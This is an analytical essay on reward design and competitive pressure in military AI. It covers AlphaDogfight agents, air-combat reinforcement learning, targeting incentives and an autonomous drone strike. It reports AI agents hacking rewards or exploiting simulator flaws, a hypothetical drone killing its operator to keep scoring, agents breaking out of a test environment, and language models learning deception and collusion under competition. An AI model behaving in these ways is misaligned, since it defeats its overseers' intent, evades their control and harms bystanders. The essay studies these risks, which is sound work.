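The shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Pope and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a term for position behind the opponent in the shooters' reward. The reward also lacked a penalty for getting too close, but adding it would have done little to discourage head-on passes, because that penalty applied only during a pursuit from behind, to stop the agent from overshooting.

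The comparison between the three policies is informative because they all flew in the same simulator, but it is not fully controlled. The control zone policy trained from a wide range of starting positions, while the shooters always began with one aircraft already in the other's gun zone and with ten times the normal health. These differences may also have affected how the policies attacked.

Lockheed's agents trained first against simple scripted opponents. Once an agent won more often than it lost, the engineers added earlier versions of it, its separate policies and imitations of other teams' agents. Past results then determined how often each opponent appeared, so that the agent met difficult opponents more often than those it always beat. Each opponent's chance of selection stayed between 0.2% and 11.7%, which kept some variety in the training.

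The reward contained expert advice about good flying, but the team chose between versions of the agent by their wins and losses. It built 13 versions of the complete agent, tested each in 300 fights, and submitted the one with the largest margin of wins over losses, 191 to 57.

### How Heron won

Heron used a simpler reward. Its vice president, Brett Darcey, says in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the reward was based mainly on the angle and distance to the target. Heron trained its agent in a league of competing versions, and the version it submitted had the equivalent of 31 years of flight time.

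The agent's most successful tactic was to turn towards its opponent at the start of the fight and fly straight at it while firing. It veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). Darcey says the engineers "never told it to shoot on the merge like that" (the merge is when two fighters meet). He thinks the tactic emerged because the agents had become so good at conventional manoeuvres that many fights ended in draws. Versions that scored in the opening pass won more often, and Heron kept the winners.

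In *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Ben Bell, a senior engineer at Heron, told Sandboxx News that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk. It would therefore take a head-on pass with a 51% chance of a kill. If the pass ends with one aircraft destroyed and the alternative is a draw worth zero, a pass with probability p of winning is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. If losing its own aircraft counted L times as much as destroying the enemy's, the agent would need p to exceed L / (1 + L). At L = 9, it would refuse any pass with less than a 90% chance of success. Bell said Heron could adjust the agent to give more priority to its own safety.

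A pilot has good reason to want a larger L. A pilot who flew ten passes, each with a 51% chance of survival, would have about one chance in 840 of surviving them all. The simulated agent starts every fight with a new aircraft, so survival counts only toward the current result. An air force might accept such odds for a cheap drone, but not for a fighter with a person on board.

Heron's agent scored 213 kills and suffered 16 losses against the other teams' software, by the Center for Public Integrity's count. It beat Lockheed's agent 16 to 4 in the final. Pope and colleagues report that their Lockheed agent made 7% more shots in that match, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, Lockheed's agent tended to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. They suspect that the extra health used in training had trained their agent for a longer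 fight.

Lockheed may also have lost the championship because its published reward formulas favored more caution than the contest's rules did. The reward for holding the opponent in the gun cone faded out below about 1,000 feet, but the penalty for being in the opponent's cone remained almost at full strength down to about 500. In a nose-to-nose exchange at 600 feet, both aircraft took damage at the same rate under the contest's rules. Lockheed's agent, however, received nearly the full penalty and almost no reward, so breaking off was the better choice for it.

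Heron's agent then faced a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, and won all five fights. DeMay and colleagues say Banger survived the opening passes only in the fifth, by manoeuvring hard to prolong the fight. A US Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by the pilot. Lockheed's agent also beat an instructor-course graduate 5–0, with a mixture of aggressive shots and patient positioning. An agent therefore did not need extreme aggression to beat a human pilot under these conditions, though such aggression did help against other software.

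### The score, the simulator and the pilot's training

The score encouraged head-on attacks by giving the same credit for damage from any direction and more credit at close range. Heron's equal weighting made slightly favourable odds acceptable, and its league preserved the versions that won. None of this required a fault in the learning algorithm, because the head-on attack was a good tactic under the contest's rules.

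The simulator made the tactic much easier to carry out by giving each agent the exact position and movement of both aircraft, without sensor errors. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the final says in Aviation Today (2020) that this never happens in real combat. Darcey acknowledges the advantage and says the contest was meant to show that the technology deserved serious attention. The pilot's virtual-reality headset was a poor substitute for the view from a cockpit, but the simulation also let him make turns at nine times the force of gravity without the physical strain.

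It also left out some dangers. Pope and colleagues list enemy fire and flying too low as the ways to lose, and don't mention collisions or debris. The Center for Public Integrity explains that a real pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. The Navy commander adds that rules of engagement, which tell pilots when they may fire, played no part in the contest.

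Pilots' training habits gave the machine a further advantage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) normally require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in mock combat. Pilots must also stop a gun attack from near head-on once they are within 9,000 feet. Since the guns in AlphaDogfight worked only within 3,000 feet, every head-on attack that scored would have broken this rule. The manual postdates the contest, but the Center for Public Integrity reported the 500-foot rule at the time, and the Navy commander describes a similar ban on frontal gun attacks, which he says is why most pilots have no habit of making them. Pilots could ignore these training rules in a real war, but the risk of collision would be the same.

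Correcting only the reward or only the simulator would leave part of the problem unsolved. If designers penalised collisions but kept the perfect information, an agent could still pass within 100 feet because it could predict that it would miss. If they added sensor errors but no penalty, collisions would become more common and the reward would do little to discourage them.

Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, changed both in a much simpler two-dimensional simulator. They added random errors to the enemy's apparent position and heading. In tests without self-play, an agent that used only the latest reading reached a best score of 107 at the lowest noise level and 19 at the highest. Giving it the last eight readings raised its best score at the highest noise level to 45. Perfect information can therefore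 account for a large part of an agent's apparent skill, although the size of the effect could be quite different in a realistic F-16 simulation.

Their reward also gives −1 for a collision, the same as for the worst possible position in front of an enemy's guns. If both aircraft use this reward, both receive −1 when they collide, so the game is no longer zero-sum. This can greatly change an agent's choices. Suppose the safer of two ways to fly a head-on pass wins 60% of the time, loses 39% and ends in a collision 1% of the time. The riskier way wins 50%, loses 28% and ends in a collision 22% of the time. If a collision counts as zero because both sides lose an aircraft, the riskier pass scores 0.22 and the safer one 0.21. If it counts as −1, the safer pass scores 0.20 and the riskier one zero.

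DARPA's programme later moved from simulators to real aircraft. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported on a flight by the X-62A, a modified F-16.

### Costs other than losing

Research from 2025 and 2026 has extended learned air combat to teams and missiles, and much of it still centres the reward on victory. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), the reward is 1,000 for a win, minus 1,000 for a defeat and zero for any other result. Smaller terms reward a good firing position and penalise exposure to an incoming missile. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) rewards the elimination of an opponent and adds guidance along the way. Its simulated F-16s carry limited supplies of missiles and countermeasures, so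 an agent has to ration them to win.

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) includes a relative measure in its reward. For each pair of opposing aircraft, it takes the angle by which the enemy's nose points away from the agent's aircraft and subtracts the angle by which the agent's nose points away from the enemy. If these angles are 150 and 20 degrees, the pair scores (150 − 20) / 180, or about 0.72. The reward averages this score over all pairs, so a team can gain as much by making the enemy point the wrong way as by improving its own aim.

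Other rewards include penalties that apply even when the agent wins. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 0.1 for each shot in one of its policies, and 5 if the aircraft crashes or the enemy destroys it, so fifty shots carry the same penalty as losing the aircraft. The same work gives more credit for a kill from behind, which favours the kind of position that Lockheed's shooters had no incentive to seek. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), the team loses points for each of its aircraft that the enemy destroys, so a victory scores higher when the team loses no aircraft.

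*BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, has the longest list of terms. It penalizes missile launches and duplicate launches, and has terms for safe altitude, survival and the final result. Researchers set the weight of each term, and a weight of zero switches it off. Two teams using the same simulator can therefore train agents that differ greatly in how much risk they take and how much they waste, so the published weights matter as much as the list of terms.

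An adversarial task does not always need a competitive objective. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) trains a drone to reach a destination in hostile airspace. The drone receives rewards for getting closer and for arriving, and penalties for entering enemy radar range, leaving the permitted area or failing. It receives no reward for enemy losses. The enemy still tries to stop the drone, but the drone has no incentive to seek a fight it can fly around.

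Most of the penalties in these rewards protect the agent's own aircraft or conserve its weapons. They are useful to a commander and can discourage some reckless tactics. But none of the terms described above represents people on the ground, an opponent who is trying to withdraw, or the place where wreckage falls. Penalizing such harm would also require changing the simulator, because an agent can learn from a penalty only if its actions sometimes trigger it. A simulator that models only aircraft and missiles would first need to include people on the ground and opponents who sometimes stop fighting.

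## What pushes armed forces towards more competitive machines?

Engineers write the reward function, but armed forces decide which machines to buy and what those machines must do. Speed, jamming, numbers and the way commanders measure success all favour machines that need less human involvement and are judged by their hits. Some of this pressure comes from the enemy, and some comes from the armed forces themselves.

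### Speed

When two forces find each other at the same moment, the one that decides later may never get to act. Suppose one side's software fires at once with a 60% chance of a kill, while the other side spends a few more seconds checking to get a 90% chance. The fast side wins 60% of these encounters. The careful side has to survive the first shot and then hit, so it wins 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first directive on autonomous weapons, quotes former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work on this worry. Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

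The argument is strongest for air defence, because missiles can arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. An older briefing by POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that crews have seldom used the automatic modes in combat, and he recalled friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot system in 2003.

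Britain wants to make decisions faster across its whole force, and is planning a network called the Digital Targeting Web to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The government has announced £1 billion for it and, according to POST, promised a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) tells suppliers that British forces must "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster" than their adversaries. It asks for designs that suit "machine-speed operations" but keep humans in the loop.

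*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, quotes blunter language from the programme's slides for industry. The principles on the slides include "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast, Sylvia and Savill object that safeguards add steps to a process and so cannot speed it up. They are mostly right, although a legal review finished before a war takes up no time during it.

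Speed matters much less against a building than against a mobile launcher, which may drive off within minutes. Yet staff preparing the US strikes on Iran in 2026 had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, many of them fixed sites. They did in days what had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars. The strikes on the school in Minab reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Tollast and colleagues note that reports blame human error, so the case is weak evidence against targeting software. A rapid opening attack gives the enemy less time to disperse, but commanders choose whether to start a campaign that way, and this is a much weaker reason for haste than an incoming missile.

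### Jamming

Pilots usually steer drones by radio, and a jammer drowns out the signal. A drone that cannot continue alone is then useless. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 70% of the time when the link holds and never when it breaks, while a self-guided drone hits 50% of the time in both cases. The self-guided drone hits more often overall if jamming breaks the link on more than about 29% of flights.

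The enemy can also trace a radio link back to the people using it. Tollast and colleagues count 170 drone crews in a single Russian army and say the signals from their control stations are critical for deciding what to strike first. Autonomy can protect the crew as well as the attack, because a crew that can stop transmitting after launch is harder to find.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, singled out the Russian Lancet as particularly difficult to defend against. The Lancet is an attack drone that tracks its target with an onboard computer. The drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia also flew without a link.

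These cases show that self-guidance is useful under jamming, but they are much weaker evidence that jamming forces an army to let the machine choose the target. A drone that loses its link in the last kilometre only has to keep tracking a vehicle that a person has already picked. If jamming covers the whole route, the commander can still limit the drone to a fixed object. Pilots can also steer some drones through an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone, which radio jamming does not affect. The ability to call off an attack is harder to replace, because a jammer that blocks the pilot's steering commands also blocks the order to stop.

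### Numbers

Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Scharre argues that software faces no such limit and could coordinate 10,000 drones attacking from several directions. He expects this shift to take decades. When he spoke to Rodriguez, people still controlled most drones in Ukraine remotely, and the drones did not cooperate with one another. But governments are buying for a future with more machines per person. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe Replicator, a Pentagon programme that set out to field thousands of uncrewed machines within two years. The South China Morning Post's *Self-flying jets, drones, no-crew subs* (2026) reports that Britain's defence plan of June 2026 includes drones, self-flying fighter jets and uncrewed submarines.

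Armed forces are also short of people to choose targets. Counter-terrorism might involve one planned operation every few weeks, but Tollast and colleagues expect a major war to produce hundreds of targets a day. One European general wants to identify 3,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds.

A large army could find enough people to check targets at that rate without automation if it gave the work priority. If each target took one person ten minutes, 3,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is a day's work for about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. At an hour per target, the army would need 375 people. Training that many would be hard, and some decisions need a senior officer or a lawyer. But armies want targeting software partly because it reduces the number of staff they need, so the shortage is partly one they choose.

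### Points for hits

In September 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* connects this attitude to a January 2026 Pentagon memo that calls for removing "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. Under the memo, AI agents would work on everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and hitting it. In the same month Britain's defence ministry gave 26 companies a four-year contract under Asgard, an army targeting programme. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes the aim as greater "lethality" and reports critics' warnings that faster targeting will kill more civilians.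 Because lethality measures what a force can do to its enemy, making it the goal of a whole army leaves out much the same things as a reward for kills does.

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme gives military units points for verified strikes, which they can exchange for equipment in an online store. A unit uploads video of a strike to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1 check the footage before the unit receives its points. Ukrainian National Guard units have earned more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), so a point is worth about $115. *What do front-line units pick most* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the store lists 1,800 items and delivers those in stock in about eight days.

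The defence ministry can redirect units' effort by changing the scoring. In March 2026 it extended the scheme to snipers and short-range air defence (Литвин, 2026, *У 2026 році Міноборони покращило стимулювання захисників*). On 4 December it announced that air-defence units would earn five times as many points for downing a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 as for an ordinary Shahed-type drone, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026). A crew with a 60% chance of hitting an ordinary Shahed will now earn more points on average by targeting a jet drone if it has more than a 12% chance of hitting the jet drone. This suits Ukraine if a jet drone does five times as much damage as an ordinary one, but if it does only twice as much, crews that follow the points will let too many ordinary drones through.

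*Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October. The scheme may have contributed to the rise, since it sends equipment to units that have shown they can use it, but Ukraine may also have had more or better drones by October. Because the scheme rewards footage, it also encourages units to record hits that they might once have left unreported. The totals include hits that the target survived.

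Points also influence which machines an army gets. Units that score well can order more drones, and they have good reason to choose models that hit often, so manufacturers compete on hits. This resembles the leagues in which Heron's simulated pilots trained, where winning versions stayed in the pool. Averre adds that the strike footage helps engineers and AI systems learn what works.

Tollast and colleagues criticise the kind of measure that Ukraine's scheme uses, though they do not discuss the scheme itself. They think the goal of "XX targets in XX time" in the British slides could increase lethality while displacing the political and human judgement that wins wars. They also see some evidence from Ukraine that the hunt for drone crews can divert reconnaissance from more valuable targets, such as supply depots. A points scheme could correct this if the ministry awarded more points for depots.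 Черненко (2026) reports in *Бойцы ВСУ за еБали заказали уже полмиллиона дронов* that soldiers can earn points for more than killing Russian troops. Rewarding a crew for rightly holding its fire would be much harder, because there is no hit to film.

### A prisoner's dilemma over autonomy

Many people think these pressures trap states in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs here are invented:

| | State B keeps human control | State B automates |
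|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps human control** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +1 |
| **State A automates** | A: +1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A does better by automating whether or not B automates, and the same is true for B. So both automate and end up with −2, when they could have had 0. The argument depends on four premises.

The first pressure is that a state gains by automating even if no other state does. Interceptors and jammed drones support this, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that the government also gains politically, because losing fewer soldiers makes it easier to fight. The evidence from whole campaigns is less clear. Tollast and colleagues, writing in August 2026, describe the targeting in Gaza and Iran as historic in speed and scale but considered neither war a strategic victory.

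The second premise is that a state holding back alone does worse than one that joins in. Work fears this, and his fear is realistic wherever the first shot usually decides the fight. It is less convincing if the automated side wastes its weapons on decoys.

The third premise is that both states would prefer a world in which neither automates. Scharre compares automation to poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed the gas partly out of fear of French research, and it added to the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. Automation could similarly leave every government with wars that it cannot control. Anyone who expects machines to make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers may reject this premise, in which case mutual automation would not be a tragedy.

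The last premise is that the states cannot make an agreement that holds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how Cold War rivals solved a similar problem. A treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for software, and an army could remove a requirement for human approval with an update after the inspectors left. This premise seems to me the strongest of the four for autonomy itself, though states could still agree to limit things that inspectors can count, such as launchers.

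### Spending, reliability and the wrong targets

Scharre disputes that there is an arms race. He uses a definition by the scholar Michael Wallace, who looked for rivals whose military spending grows by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. AI accounted for about $5 billion of US defence spending in 2020, or 0.7%, and Scharre put the share at roughly 1% in 2025. These figures make it hard to argue that states are exhausting themselves to keep up, but they are a poor test of competition over autonomy. If AI takes 1% of the budget, the Pentagon could double its AI spending in a year and raise its total spending by only 1%. Scharre still sees a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe.

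Wallace also required the growth to come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes. Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who suggest that China's leaders want military AI partly because they distrust their own officers. A government with that motive might keep automating even if its rivals stopped, so a deal with them would not remove the pressure to automate.

Commanders have their own reasons to resist unreliable machines. Scharre describes a strong belief among senior US officers that humans should stay in the loop, and armies often accept heavier or slower equipment because it is more robust. In the game, if faults turn the gain from automating alone into a loss, from +1 to −1, a state does best to hold back as long as its rival does, but it would still automate if it expected its rival to.

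But armed forces also tolerate a good deal of risk to get a weapon they want. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

Killing the wrong people also harms an army militarily. A US strike in Somalia in September 2016 killed up to 22 members of friendly forces (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Whether a person or a program makes such an error, the army loses allies and wastes ammunition, so even a commander who cared only about winning would want to prevent it.

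That self-interest protects friendly troops better than it protects civilians on the enemy's side, whom an army has mainly legal, political and moral reasons to spare. Those restraints can weaken. The Pentagon has cut its civilian protection offices, and some practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that rigorous safeguards are an unacceptable handicap against enemies who ignore them. Better software will not necessarily compensate for weaker restraints. Shabibi found no evidence that early US experiments with military AI in Somalia reduced harm.

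## What happens when the score and the intention differ?

None of the air-combat rewards described so far has a term for people on the ground, so training on them does not discourage an agent from hurting anyone there. Researchers call it a harmful side effect when a machine does its job but damages something its score leaves out. In reward hacking, by contrast, the machine scores well while defeating the purpose of the score. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) classes reward hacking as a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to serve its purpose less well once someone optimises for it.

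Suppose a drone earns a point for every armoured vehicle it hits. If it learns to dive on burnt-out wrecks because they don't move or hide, it is hacking the reward, since the enemy loses nothing. If it destroys a working vehicle and the blast kills a family next door, the hit achieves what was intended and the deaths are a side effect. Comparing the score with the enemy's actual losses would expose the hits on wrecks, but not the deaths next door.

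### What an opponent changes

An opponent makes side effects worse when harm to others brings an advantage. In a hypothetical example, opposing drones hunt each other above a town. If both fly high, each wins half the fights. A drone that flies low among the roofs wins 60% of its fights against a high-flying opponent, but one low flight in 20 injures someone on the ground. Against a low-flying opponent, flying low raises a drone's share of wins from 40% to 50%. Training on wins alone therefore favours low flight on both sides. Each side then still wins half the fights, but 100 fights injure about ten people instead of none.

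A penalty can prevent this only if it outweighs the advantage. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, flying low gains 0.10 per fight, so the penalty for an injury must exceed 0.10 / 0.05 = 2, the value of two wins. If the same drone instead delivers supplies unopposed, and succeeds on 99% of high flights and 99.2% of low ones, a penalty of just over 0.04 is enough. A penalty chosen for deliveries would therefore be fifty times too small in combat.

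Opponents encourage reward hacking in a similar way, by making the intended task harder. As enemy crews get better at hiding their working tanks, hitting wrecks becomes a relatively easier way for a drone to score if it is scored by hits.

### Hide-and-seek

In a 2019 experiment, competing against an opponent led agents to find a flaw in their simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 if the seekers could see any. The seekers' reward was the opposite, so the game was zero-sum. The agents received no reward for using the boxes or ramps.

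After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to use ramps to climb over, and about 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps out of reach. The researchers had expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

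The seekers found the trick about 270 million games after the hiders began locking the ramps. They would have had little use for it if the ramps had still worked. Whether it counts as reward hacking is debatable, because the seekers did find the hiders. In a clearer case, the researchers set no penalty for leaving the play area, and a few hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. This kept them out of sight but abandoned the game.

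The hiders stopped the seekers from riding boxes because it lowered the hiders' score. A trick that harmed only bystanders would not have lowered either team's score, so neither team would have had a reason to stop it.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. When the operator forbade some of the strikes, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower instead. Many news outlets reported this as a real test.

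The story was a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of how any drone has behaved, even in a simulator. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that "We've never run that experiment".

Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and a simple example can show why. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids strikes on four. Obeying earns 6 points. If strikes still count after the operator is dead, killing the operator earns 10. A 5-point penalty for the killing lowers that to 5, which is less than obeying earns, but destroying the tower still earns 10.

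Whether a drone learns to silence its operator depends partly on how the designers score unapproved strikes. If only approved strikes earn points, the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator. The drone must also have some way to do it during training, and a simulator that contains only aircraft and missile sites doesn't provide one.

A safe scoring rule is harder to design for a weapon built to keep attacking under jamming, because its software has to treat silence from the operator as permission to attack, at least for a target that someone approved before launch. If engineers trained such a weapon by reward, and the operator's messages could only lower its score, losing the link would benefit the weapon. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) reports that experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 in pursuit of a score on a hacking evaluation.

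### Language models that compete

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measures how training a language model to win over an audience affects its honesty. El and Zou had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news events. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

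El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new examples for each task and used GPT-4o to check the texts for specific harms. The table shows the share of harmful texts before and after training with text feedback. The last column is the tuned model's win rate against its untuned version, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and harm | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Gain in win rate (Qwen; Llama) |
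|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% | 0.52; 5.93 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 3.04; 4.87 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% | 3.04; 4.87 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 7.51; 2.43 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% | 7.51; 2.43 |

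Nine of the ten shares rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The tuned Llama was more persuasive to real people too, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

But many of the changes are small. Without text feedback, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales from either kind of training, so the extra misrepresentation brought little advantage. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. People checked GPT-4o's verdicts on only 20 texts for each harm. If the tuned models' style led GPT-4o to misjudge even half a per cent more texts, that could account for several of the increases.

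El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of life stories. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. Election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. The evidence is therefore better for misrepresentation and populist language than for the other harms. The experiments also compare tuned models with untuned ones, so they don't separate the effect of learning to win from the effect of tuning in general. Tuning another copy of the model on randomly chosen versions would help separate the two.

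Two experiments from 2026 test related ideas, though neither repeats El and Zou's design. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, then review the session and rewrite their own instructions. Where the rules allowed deception, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 12% to 56% after the rewriting, and it made false claims more often. But even without any rewriting or explicit permission to deceive, each of the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of its single-round sessions. Restrained deception won more often than constant lying.

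*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied competition between language models without training them to win. In 20 simulations, each a year long, the models ran rival vending-machine businesses and tried to make a profit. Their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Of the 2,583 emails they exchanged, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Running low on stock raised the odds of sending such an email by a factor of 1.58, and receiving one raised the odds of replying with another by a factor of 1.65. A model's performance did not predict how often it misbehaved. Since all the emails came from competing businesses, the study cannot establish how much of the misbehaviour competition caused.

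### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that a pilot normally steers by radio. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a self-guided version that carries only a camera and an onboard computer, with no antenna. Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reports that three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using this version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia.

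The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), the drone arrived in a group of about six, none of them transmitting, and carried terrain images that could keep it on its programmed course. Investigators believe that once the drone nears the place its operator has chosen, the software picks the final target, in this case propane tanks at a petrol station. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that the drone crashed into a wall before reaching the tanks.

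The Insider lists the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) reports that the emergency service had counted two dead and nine injured that evening, including an injured eight-year-old boy. This count and Beskrestnov's warning both predate the newspaper's investigation, so the evidence for the strike and the drone's presence in the area does not depend on it.

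The evidence about this drone is weaker. Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that the drone's computer was unencrypted and that experts had read from its code which types of target it would attack. The reporters photographed computers from two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. The account is probably right, given the missing antennas and the similar wreckage that Ukraine had found earlier, but the details of the drone's instructions come from one side in the war.

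If those details are correct, a flying error explains why the drone exploded where it did. Better flying would not have made the attack safe, because a drone that cleared the building would have dived on propane tanks at a petrol station with people nearby, and might have killed more of them.

A poor target profile is a less convincing explanation. Beskrestnov, quoted in Gwara Media (2026), describes a very loose profile, under which the drone flies in a given direction and attacks the first warehouse that looks like its example. The Zaporizhzhia operators had narrowed the attack to one station, and there is no sign in the published findings that the software mistook something else for a tank, so more accurate recognition would have changed little. A profile that ruled out an attack when people were close might have saved lives, but only if the camera could detect people taking shelter and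 the drone had somewhere safe to go instead.

Most of the blame belongs to the objective people gave the drone. They sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city, on a morning when people were there, and had no way to call it off. They seem to have chosen petrol stations deliberately, since Gwara Media reports that self-guided Russian drones of another model attacked several in Kharkiv in May. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which matters in court, where intent has to be proved. But the place they chose made civilian deaths foreseeable, whichever tank the software picked.

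This was probably not reward hacking. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that these drones usually run a standard image-recognition network, which does not learn from a reward. Nothing in the reported design reflected concern for civilians, so the drone's objective differed from the operators' intention only if they had such concern.

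Pressure from an opponent still shaped the design. Russian engineers, not a learning algorithm, gave up the ability to call off an attack in order to escape Ukrainian jamming. They also have little military reason to correct this kind of flying error, because a drone that hits a wall costs Russia only a cheap airframe and a computer worth a few hundred dollars.

### From games and language models to weapons

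The evidence from hide-and-seek applies best to weapons that learn by reward against an opponent, as the AlphaDogfight agents did. A new tactic may appear only after hundreds of millions of games, so testers who examine an early version can miss it. Tricks like box-riding are unlikely to work in the real world, because they depend on a flaw in the simulator. A drone that relied on such a trick would miss its targets, and testers would probably notice. But a tactic that works in real flight and harms only bystanders would pass the same tests.

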